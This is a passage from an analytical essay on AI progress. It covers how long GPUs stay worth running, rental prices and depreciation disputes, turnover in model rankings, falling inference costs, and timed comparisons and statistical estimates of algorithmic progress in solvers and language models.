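For the old chip, *s* is 0.40/1.90, or 21%, and its life is 3.9 years. If performance per dollar grew only 33% a year, as Epoch AI estimated for 2006–2021, the chip would last 5.5 years. In practice, chips should last somewhat longer than the formula gives, because energy efficiency has improved more slowly than performance per dollar.

A shortage of chips keeps old ones in service. If scarcity doubles the new chip's purchase price, each unit of work on it costs $1.80, and the old chip is worth running for another 3.8 years instead of 2.3. If new chips are sold out, the old one is worth running as long as customers will pay more than $0.40 per unit of work.

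A shortage of power can have the opposite effect. Suppose an owner can buy new chips but can't get more electricity, and each kilowatt supports one unit of work an hour on old chips and two on new ones. Each hour, a kilowatt of old chips earns the price of one unit minus $0.40, while a kilowatt of new chips earns the price of two units minus their full cost of $2.00. Once a unit sells for more than $1.60, the owner makes more by replacing the old chips, even though they are still very profitable.

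### Rents and resale prices

Rental prices are a useful check on how quickly chips are displaced, because they reflect the current value of a chip's work rather than what its owner paid for it. According to Zeoli, an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $3.60 in early 2025. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) took the fall in rental prices as evidence that the market for older chips was failing. In December 2025, an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35. Princeton CITP thought these prices covered little more than operating costs. It expected Nvidia's Blackwell chips to soon make H100s not worth running in data centres short of power.

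The claim about operating costs looks wrong. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run and rents for $1.02 to $1.58. His estimate includes only power and data-centre space, but most owners would still have a comfortable margin even if the true cost were twice as high.

The forecast hasn't come true so far either. H100 rental prices rose as Blackwell chips went into service in large numbers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts reached $2.35 an hour by March 2026, up almost 40% in five months. Half the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left to rent, and some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis attributes this partly to demand for AI agents and image and video generation, and partly to memory prices, which made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or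 abandoned installations, a real case of the chip shortage in the invented example.

By October 2026 rents were higher again, though the size of the increase is unclear. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures from Ornn, a company that sells price data. H100 rents had risen 35% since January according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, and 54% according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The difference may come from confusing two measures, the rise since January and the gap from a steady six-year decline. In both reports, even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive.

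The sources also disagree about H100 rental prices in the first quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices rose, while in Ornn's data rents fell at one point to about 23% below their January level. They may differ because they cover different kinds of rental. According to SemiAnalysis, providers often keep posted prices unchanged for months and let occupancy vary, and most capacity is rented through private contracts of six months or more. SemiAnalysis has a stake in this market too, since it sells rental data and arranges some of the deals.

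The oldest chips have kept losing value. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), the median posted rent for chips released before 2020 falls from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. Over the same period, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rises from $1.35 to $1.60. These figures are rough because the mix of listings changes from month to month.

Of the chips still in wide use, the A100 has the most complete rental price history. Amazon's cloud business introduced it at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and Zeoli calculates that its rent has since fallen 18% a year. The price of the same peak performance on new chips fell by about a third a year, so scarcity has probably held up the value of older chips. Elon Musk has claimed that H100s now rent for more than when they were new, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*, but Zeoli's price history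 for the H100, which ends at $2.75 an hour in September 2026, doesn't support this.

Resale prices are harder to interpret. According to data from the price tracker Silicon Data, cited by Multiplayer.it, used A100s and H100s are worth well more than they would be after a steady five-year decline, and B200s sell for 158% of their original price. A used chip can cost more than it did new only if buyers can't easily get another. In *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, Laurent (2026) found asking prices for the smaller version of the A100 ranging from $2,000–4,000 in an online comment to about $7,800 for refurbished cards. He concludes that such figures don't establish a general discount for used chips.

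### The dispute over accounting lives

The service life of a chip also affects reported profits, because companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life (depreciation). *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight.

Amazon lengthened the expected life of its servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Many other technology companies also lengthened theirs between 2020 and 2024. In 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers, while Meta extended its estimate further, according to the National Law Review. Meta's new estimate of 5.5 years cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*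 (2026). Six years was the most common estimate in theCUBE Research's comparison of 2025 accounts.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before 2008, accused the largest buyers of inflating their profits this way. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to Dubach's summary, Burry argued that the hardware becomes obsolete in two to three years.

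Nvidia replied to Burry in a seven-page memo to analysts, The American Bazaar reports. It argued that customers assume useful lives of four to six years because chips last that long in practice, and that A100s from 2020 were still heavily used. *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave pointed to its five-year customer contracts. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged part of the concern, saying that Microsoft had begun to space out its purchases so that its chips wouldn't all become obsolete at once, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025).

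The evidence so far suggests that two to three years is too short an estimate of a chip's useful life. That figure is how often Nvidia releases new products, and owners have earned money from A100s for twice as long. But the companies' strongest evidence for longer lives comes from a period of shortage. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, when H100 contract prices were at their lowest. Jensen Huang of Nvidia now talks of eight years or more, but no H100 or A100 is old enough to test that claim.

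Nadella argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports his claim that Microsoft raised the throughput of its Copilot services by more than 50% in one quarter. But software that speeds up old and new chips equally would not change when owners retire the old ones, because it cuts the cost of work on both by the same proportion.

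Rajgopal thinks the debate confuses whether old chips still work with whether the accounts are right and whether the investment paid off. Zeoli accepts a six-year lifetime but objects to charging the same depreciation every year. He estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $14,700 in its third. Equal charges of $6,667 a year make a young fleet look more profitable than it will be later.

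### Turnover at the top of the model rankings

AI models replace one another even faster than chips do. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

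At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, scores rise by only about 2 points in seven weeks, while Epoch AI's confidence intervals for the leading models are 9 to 12 points wide. Some of that error is probably common to all the models, which would make their order more reliable than the intervals suggest. Still, some changes of lead are too small to be sure of. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but a later Epoch AI table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points.

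Turnover also depends on how often developers release models. GPT-5 Pro scored half a point more than GPT-5 had two months earlier, whereas GPT-5.5 Pro beat the seven-week-old GPT-5.4 Pro by 3.4 points. If every developer split each release into two smaller ones, the lead could change twice as often even if the trend stayed the same. The lead would also change more often if more developers were near the top. GPT-4's long lead may therefore reflect how far behind its rivals were as much as how fast progress was in 2023.

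Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also catch up with the best closed models fairly soon. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.7 on the index. In Epoch AI's table, the first closed model to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, seven months earlier. By the same comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, lagged by five months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

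This lag measures how quickly followers catch up, so it could stay at seven months even if leaders and followers slowed down together.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score is better evidence of progress than how quickly models are displaced, because it measures how large each improvement is. Providers of language models charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the token price for a given level of performance was falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. But reasoning models generate many more tokens per answer, so a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use.

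Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the price of running a whole benchmark fell for models with equal scores, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated each price by multiplying the number of tokens the model used by the lowest price per token any provider charged for it. Their main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, all models (90% interval) | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after hardware gains |
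|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7× (0.7–32) | – | – |

The open-weight figures are meant to remove the effect of competition. Any provider can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it, and a fall in that price should reflect better technology more than thinner profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues divided by about 1.43 to account for better chips, which left about 3× a year. They attribute this to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better data and distillation. Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 would barely change the result.

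This 3× measures savings in running models, which a developer can achieve without making training any cheaper. The rate of algorithmic progress in the worked example for effective compute is also 3×, but it is a separate quantity.

The estimate also depends heavily on the sample. When Gundlach and colleagues include every open-weight model on GPQA-Diamond, the price falls only 1.2× a year, and after the hardware adjustment, none of that fall can be attributed to algorithms. They prefer the narrower sample because buyers who care about cost pick the cheapest model that is good enough, while developers of other models may have aimed for speed or for skills the benchmark doesn't test. The software engineering result rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no progress.

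Prices fell much faster for high-scoring models than for low-scoring ones. On GPQA-Diamond, they fell by a factor of 31 a year for the best-scoring group and 1.7 a year for the weakest. A quoted rate therefore means little without the level of ability it applies to.

Users get these savings almost entirely by switching to newer models. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in which a developer changed the price of an existing proprietary model. A few older models became more expensive, generally because the cheapest providers had stopped offering them.

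The cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose between 3× and 18× a year. Scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant. A new leader may therefore have gained its place partly by using more computation per answer, which the ranking does not show.

### Displacement after a slowdown

Rapid displacement could continue long after progress had slowed, because a small improvement is enough to win orders or first place in a ranking. A slowdown would be easier to see in how long chips stay worth running. If performance per dollar grew 10% a year instead of 49%, the old chip in the hypothetical example would be worth running for 16 years rather than four. But a shortage of new chips also extends service lives, as it did in 2026, so a long service life is weak evidence of slower improvement unless prices and performance also indicate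 a slowdown.

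## Timed comparisons of old and new algorithms

Premise 2, that algorithms have improved exponentially, is easier to test in other branches of computing than in AI, because researchers can run programs from the 1990s and modern ones on the same problems and the same computer. Any difference in running time then comes from the software. If they also run both programs on an old computer, they can compare the gain from software with the gain from hardware.

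### Old and new solvers on old and new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) on both an old and a new computer. A SAT solver takes a logical formula made of true-or-false variables and tries to find values that make the whole formula true, or to show that there are none. The test used three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019, and each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The old computer had a Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one was a 2019 machine with an Intel Xeon.

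| Average number of problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems, slightly more than the 80 that old solvers solved on the new computer. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers solves it, both combinations solved 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

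The gains from hardware and algorithms can't be fully separated, though. Starting from 53 problems solved, the new computer alone adds 27 and the new solvers alone add 41, but together they add 138. One likely reason is that programmers write modern solvers for modern machines. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 solver competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, the fewest of the three new solvers. Among the old solvers, the new computer raised Siege's total from 37 problems to 93, but Grasp's only from 73 to 76.

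The number of problems solved is also a crude measure of speed. A solver that became ten times faster would solve no more problems if every unsolved problem needed a hundred times the time limit.

Solver developers had often used the test's problems to tune their programs, which probably helped the newer solvers. The test also left out solvers that spread their work over many processors, which hides part of the hardware gain.

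The choice of old solvers probably mattered more. In the late 1990s, programmers developed solvers that record why a set of choices led to a contradiction, so that they can avoid the same mistake later. All three of the old solvers in the test already did this. Fichte and colleagues also tried some solvers of an earlier type, and the best of them solved fewer than 20 of the 200 problems even on the 2019 computer. If the test had used those as its old solvers, the gains from software would have easily exceeded the gains from hardware.

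### Optimisation solvers

Companies use linear programming to find the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, within limits they can write as linear equations and inequalities. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send out, must also be whole numbers, which makes the problems much harder.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch et al., 2022) compared solvers from the start and end of that period, using the fastest old solver and the fastest new one for each problem. On average, the new solvers were about nine times as fast on linear programs and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs. Over 19 years, that is a gain of 12% and 23% a year. Part of the gain depends on chips with several processor cores, because the new solvers could use eight parallel threads while the old ones used one.

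*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) reports that successive versions of the solver CPLEX became about 29,500 times faster between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 real mixed-integer problems. A newer solver, Gurobi, added a further 39-fold speed-up by 2015. Together, these gains amount to a more than millionfold speed-up, or 1.8× a year, excluding the effect of faster computers. Bixby estimates that 2015 software on a 1991 computer would be about 400 times as fast as 1991 software on a 2015 computer.

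Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby, who ran the company that sells Gurobi, had an incentive to show large gains. They also note that the tests' time limit biased the results the other way, since the weaker early solvers probably reached it more often and so looked better than they were.

Differences in method could explain part of the gap between the two studies. Bixby follows individual products, so his figures rise when a product catches up with a competitor. Koch and colleagues count only improvements on the best solver available at the time.

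Their comparison also starts after an unusually productive period. According to Bixby, commercial solvers relied on the same basic method from 1975 to 1998, although mathematicians had published better techniques in the 1970s and 1980s. CPLEX's developers worked through this backlog in 1998. Such a backlog can produce a burst of progress long after the discoveries were made, but developers can use it up only once.

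### The 43-million-fold speed-up

The best-known figure for algorithmic progress comes from *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US president's science advisers. It cites an example from the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel, in which a production planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, 43 million times faster. The report attributes a factor of 1,000 to faster processors and a factor of 43,000 to better algorithms.

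The figure of 82 years seems to have been calculated rather than timed. Bixby describes what is probably the original test, a linear program with 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables. On the same computer, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve it, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, so the software had become about 43,500 times faster. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to allow for slower processors in 1988, gives 82 years. The factor of 43,000 therefore comes from a timed comparison, while the factor of 1,000 is a separate estimate.

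The comparison is sound, but it covers only one problem, and the gain on another could be very different. In tests on nine sizes of a military airlift model, the 2002 version of CPLEX was 4 times as fast as the 1988 version on the smallest model and about 1,700 times as fast on the largest. People who want to illustrate progress are likely to pick an example with a large gain, and Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thinks the production planning model was very likely chosen this way.

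The rate also didn't last. A 43,500-fold gain over 15 years means the software doubled in speed about every year. At that pace, linear programming solvers would have become about 750,000 times faster in 19 years, but Koch and colleagues found that they became only nine times faster over a period of that length.

### Surveys of many algorithms

Researchers can reduce the problem of hand-picked examples by looking at many algorithms. Grace collected existing records from six areas: SAT, the games of chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation, and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

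The evidence behind this range is uneven. In chess, ratings rose by about 50 points a year over four decades, and her estimate that hardware accounted for half of this is very rough. More directly, the best program of 2006 was about 200 points weaker than a later version of itself on equivalent hardware. The physics examples came from a report that argued for more spending on simulations. In factoring, the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time spent on each record had also risen about 10,000-fold since 1990, so she couldn't tell how much algorithms contributed.

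Her best data came from SAT competitions. For 189 problems that organisers used in two consecutive competitions, the best solving time fell by an average of 19% a year between 2007 and 2011. It fell by 13% a year in the first half of that period and 36% in the second, perhaps partly because the organisers changed computers. Times fell by 24% a year for problems that had taken over 100 seconds, and by 9% for those that had taken less than a second.

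Examples a researcher picked to illustrate progress looked much more impressive. One problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than comparisons designed after the results are known.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) searched 57 textbooks for important problems and traced the algorithms for each problem through more than 1,137 research papers. This gave them 113 "families" of algorithms, each containing the different ways to solve one problem. They calculated the gains from the number of steps each algorithm needs in the worst case, as a function of the problem's size, *n*, instead of timing programs. They then compared the yearly improvement with a standard measure of processor speed from 1978 to 2017.

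| Problem size | Improvement per year, median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In these fast-improving families, the first algorithm typically needed exponentially more steps as the problem grew, and a later one avoided that exponential growth. This can make a previously intractable problem routine to solve, which faster chips could not do.

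A calculated gain may not appear in practice. The formulas drop constant factors, so an algorithm with a better formula can still be slower on every problem people want to solve. This is true of the matrix multiplication methods with the best formulas, and Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation of them. To check how common this problem is, they reconstructed full step counts for 65% of the algorithm families, and the gains were almost the same as those calculated without constant factors.

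The survey covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, and it leaves out improvements that save memory or let many processors share the work. It therefore excludes most of what matters in training neural networks, where the answers are approximate and the work runs in parallel on many chips. The survey is good evidence about how much algorithmic progress varies, but it can't be used to estimate the rate of progress in AI.

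### How problem size changes the gain

The share of families that beat hardware rises with problem size because a better formula helps more on larger problems. Suppose a new method needs *n* log₂ *n* steps and replaces one that needs *n*² steps. The gain is

*n*² / (*n* log₂ *n*) = *n* / log₂ *n*.

| Problem size *n* | Steps, old method | Steps, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 1 million | 10 thousand | 100× |
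| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000× |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 30 billion | 33 million× |

Every row shows the same discovery, but the speed-up depends on the number of items being processed. A figure of 33 million times is correct for a billion items but far too high for a thousand. Sherry and Thompson find the same pattern in nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one. Better algorithms sped it up by 15× for 100 items and by about 4 million× for 100 million items.

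A single discovery can also look like continuing progress. Suppose users' problems double in size each year, growing from a thousand items to about a million in ten years. If an analyst compares the old and new methods each year on a problem of typical size, the measured gain rises from 100× to 50,000×, or 86% a year, although nobody has discovered anything since the first year. If the problems then stopped growing, the measured gain would stop rising. The scale-dependent improvements found in language models raise the same issue, because the compute used to train those models has grown quickly.

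### Jumps and limits

Chips have improved fairly smoothly, but algorithms for a single problem tend to improve in a few large steps. The algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's survey averaged only 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm. Progress can look smoother when averaged over many problems, as in the solver tests, because the large steps come at different times.

The maximum subarray problem is an extreme case. The task is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, needed about *n*³ steps for a list of *n* numbers. Researchers cut this to *n*² and then *n* log *n* within two years, and to *n* in 1982. For a list of a million numbers, this is a trillion-fold gain, compared with about 30,000-fold from hardware over 30 years, according to the Computing Community Consortium's (2024) account of a talk.

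No one will find a method that needs fundamentally fewer than *n* steps, because a program has to read every number at least once. The average rate of progress therefore depends entirely on the dates chosen. A trillion-fold gain averages 250× a year from 1977 to 1982, but 2× a year from 1977 to 2017. Someone who saw only the second figure might expect speed to double again next year, even though progress had ended decades earlier.

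Limits of this kind may be one reason algorithmic discovery has slowed. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had already reached the theoretical optimum, that the easier discoveries had been made, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods, but they can't tell which mattered most.

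Progress can also stall where no limit has been proven, and later resume. In 2015 Bixby wrote that linear programming had seen little progress since 2004. More recently, solvers have begun to use GPUs effectively for linear programs, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). This gain depended on new hardware as well as new software.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks progress in algorithms may commonly depend on faster hardware. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he suggests that researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but need faster computers to explore them. If he is right, hardware made possible some gains counted as software progress in timed comparisons, and slower progress in chips would eventually slow progress in algorithms too.

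### From solvers to image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown applied this approach to deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks. They measured how much compute it took to train later image classifiers to the accuracy of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Measuring compute excludes the effect of faster chips. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had used, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. A doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. Under another assumption about AlexNet's training, the gain is 30-fold, which is still well ahead of Moore's law.

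Hernandez and Brown's comparison starts only after AlexNet had shown that its level of accuracy was possible. Tests of optimisation solvers often include problems that the old programs couldn't solve, so their results also include some of the progress that made those problems solvable. Hernandez and Brown mention this difference, which makes their figure hard to compare with the solver speed-ups.

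Like the production planning model, AlexNet's accuracy is a single benchmark, and progress on other tasks or at higher accuracy could have been faster or slower. The solver studies make a gain of this size believable, since software has improved as much elsewhere on fixed hardware. But they also give good reason not to extrapolate the 16-month halving time. Researchers could prove that algorithms for the maximum subarray problem had reached their limit in 1982, but nobody has a comparable proof of the minimum compute needed to train an image classifier, so we can't tell from past gains how much room for improvement is left.

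## Statistical estimates from collections of past AI models

Hernandez and Brown measured progress in image classification by retraining classifiers, but retraining large language models is rarely affordable. Most estimates of algorithmic progress in AI instead use models that already exist. Analysts record each model's training compute, performance, and release date, then try to estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much came from better methods.

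### Two ways to calculate a rate

In the simpler approach, an analyst picks a benchmark score and lists the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them. If the first model to reach the score took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and another released a year later took 2 × 10²⁴, the compute requirement fell 5× in a year. With more models, the analyst plots compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a line, whose slope gives the rate at which the requirement falls.

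This approach needs few assumptions, but it often rests on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that if the compute needed for the same performance fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

The other approach is to write an equation that relates performance to compute and date, and fit it to all the models at once. This uses more of the data, since the models no longer need to have similar scores. But if the equation is wrong, the estimated rate can be wrong too, even if the fit is good.

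### A scaling law that changes with time

*Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted such an equation to more than a hundred image classifiers and found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or 2.5× a year. Hernandez and Brown's doubling time of 16 months is much longer, but it lies within the 95% interval of 4 to 25 months given in a summary of the paper. According to the summary, about 45% of the progress in image classification came from more compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data.

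*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to language models and became the standard study. Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers, and tested 25 models themselves. All the results measure loss, a model's average error in predicting text, on three standard collections of text. About 230 models had the necessary information on size, training data and date. For the main estimate, Ho and colleagues kept at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more.

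They started from a scaling law, an equation that other researchers had found by training many models of different sizes:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵃ + *B* / *D*ᵇ

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became. The other letters are constants. A larger *N* or *D* lowers the loss, but each doubling helps less than the one before.

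Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods work like a larger model and more data. In the equation, each year of progress multiplies the effective model size by a factor *p* and the effective amount of data by a factor *q*. After *t* years,

loss = *E* + *A* / (*N* × *p*ᵗ)ᵃ + *B* / (*D* × *q*ᵗ)ᵇ

The fit estimates *q* by comparing the effect of more data with the effect of a later date. If a year of progress lowers the data term as much as doubling the data does, *q* is 2. The fit estimates *p* from the size term in the same way.

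Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of data takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. If better methods multiply the effective number of parameters by *p* each year and the effective amount of data by *q*, then they multiply effective compute by *p* × *q*. For example, if *p* is 1.4 and *q* is 2, effective compute grows by 2.8× a year, and the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months.

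Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Most versions, including the one they preferred, omitted *E* because the data were too noisy to determine it. The preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in loss among the models left out, and other versions did nearly as well.

The preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ten best versions together give 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. This interval is wider because it also reflects uncertainty about which equation is right. The preprint's headline estimate is 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months.

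The published interval later became much wider. The NeurIPS conference abstract of *Algorithmic progress in language models* still gives 8 months, but with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval would be narrower than a 95% one if the data and method were the same, but Epoch AI explains that the newer interval comes from updated data. It is equivalent to a range of 1.5× to 64× a year, so "3× a year" on its own sounds far more certain than it is.

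The estimate is also fragile when the sample changes. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the neural network design behind most current language models. When Ho and colleagues left out all transformers, the central estimate barely moved, at 8.8 months, but the remaining data no longer ruled out zero progress. They estimate that the transformer alone had a compute-equivalent gain of about 7× (interval 3× to 46×), which equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

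### The 22,000-fold gain

People often cite another figure from this study, a 22,000-fold gain from better methods. Ho and colleagues got it by extending their estimated rate over 2014 to 2023. Their data start in 2012, but the earliest model whose training compute they knew dates from 2014. At one halving every 8 months, or 2.83× a year, a 22,000-fold gain takes about 9.6 years, which is consistent with that period. The eleven years from 2012 to 2023 would give about 93,000-fold at the same rate.

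The total gain is much less certain than the rate, because errors in the rate compound. Over 9.6 years, a halving time of 14 months gives a 300-fold gain, while 5 months gives more than 8 million-fold. A halving time of 22 months, the slow end of the newer interval, gives less than 40-fold.

Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, in their data. They would not expect to, because observing one directly would have required somebody in 2014 to train a model with an enormous amount of compute. So nobody can check the figure against the models in the sample. It also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which retraining experiments call into question.

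The training compute of large models grew about a millionfold over the same period. Multiplying this by 22,000 gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for about 58% of that rise.

Ho and colleagues also estimated each factor's contribution without relying on the 22,000-fold figure. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and 5% to 40% to better methods. Better methods account for about 19% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. The lower share doesn't imply that methods improved more slowly, since spending on compute grew very rapidly in those years.

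Almost all of the gain attributed to better methods came from more efficient use of data, which may reflect better algorithms or just better training text. Even data's large share is uncertain. Anson Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain from data to model size, though the overall rate of improvement stayed fairly stable.

### Newer estimates from benchmark scores

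Loss on a few collections of text gives little information about skills such as mathematics and programming, and individual benchmarks quickly become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho published with colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind in December 2025, therefore combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into one ability score for each of 179 models. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method but reports scores on a different scale.

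The calculation of algorithmic progress rests on a simple equation:

ability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*).

The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in compute but share training methods and data, so comparing them should isolate the effect of compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding those trained by distillation, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute requirement therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

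Each family has only four models. The Llama 2 models give an estimate of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 20×. A low *k* means that adding compute improves ability only slightly, so more of the improvement is attributed to methods. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Other reasonable choices give different rates too.

| Choice of method | Yearly fall in required compute | Range |
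|---|---|---|
| *k* from Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× across families |
| *k* from Llama families, models with the best methods | 9× | 3–40× across families |
| *k* from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× (95% interval) |
| *k* from all models, models with the best methods | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× (95% interval) |
| Compute and date fitted together | 20× | 7–40× (95% interval) |
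| Lines through the cheapest models | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

The narrowest interval, 2.6× to 4.8×, is not the most trustworthy, because it relies on a value of *k* calculated from all models. That calculation compared older models with newer ones that had both more compute and better methods. Some of the gain from methods was therefore counted as a gain from compute, which biases the estimate of algorithmic progress downwards.

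The line method is especially unstable. It gives a 300× yearly fall in the compute requirement for models with ability scores between 1.3 and 1.6, but only a 10× yearly fall for scores between 1.4 and 1.7. These ranges overlap by two thirds, so the difference comes more from which few models fell inside each range than from progress.

### Catching up with the leaders

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also used the line method and produced the highest of the prominent estimates. In it, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, measured how quickly developers could reproduce an ability with less compute once somebody had achieved it. He calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable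 models.

Catching up to the leading AI model can be easier than improving on it. A follower already knows the goal is possible, may learn how the leader reached it, and can train on text that the leader's model generated. None of this necessarily helps the leader build a better model.

Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with a score that averages ten benchmarks. He drew a separate line for each of a dozen score levels, with slopes ranging from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The median slope was 16×, and the average was nearly 60× when he weighted each level by how informative he judged it to be. Overall, he expected 20× for the next year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

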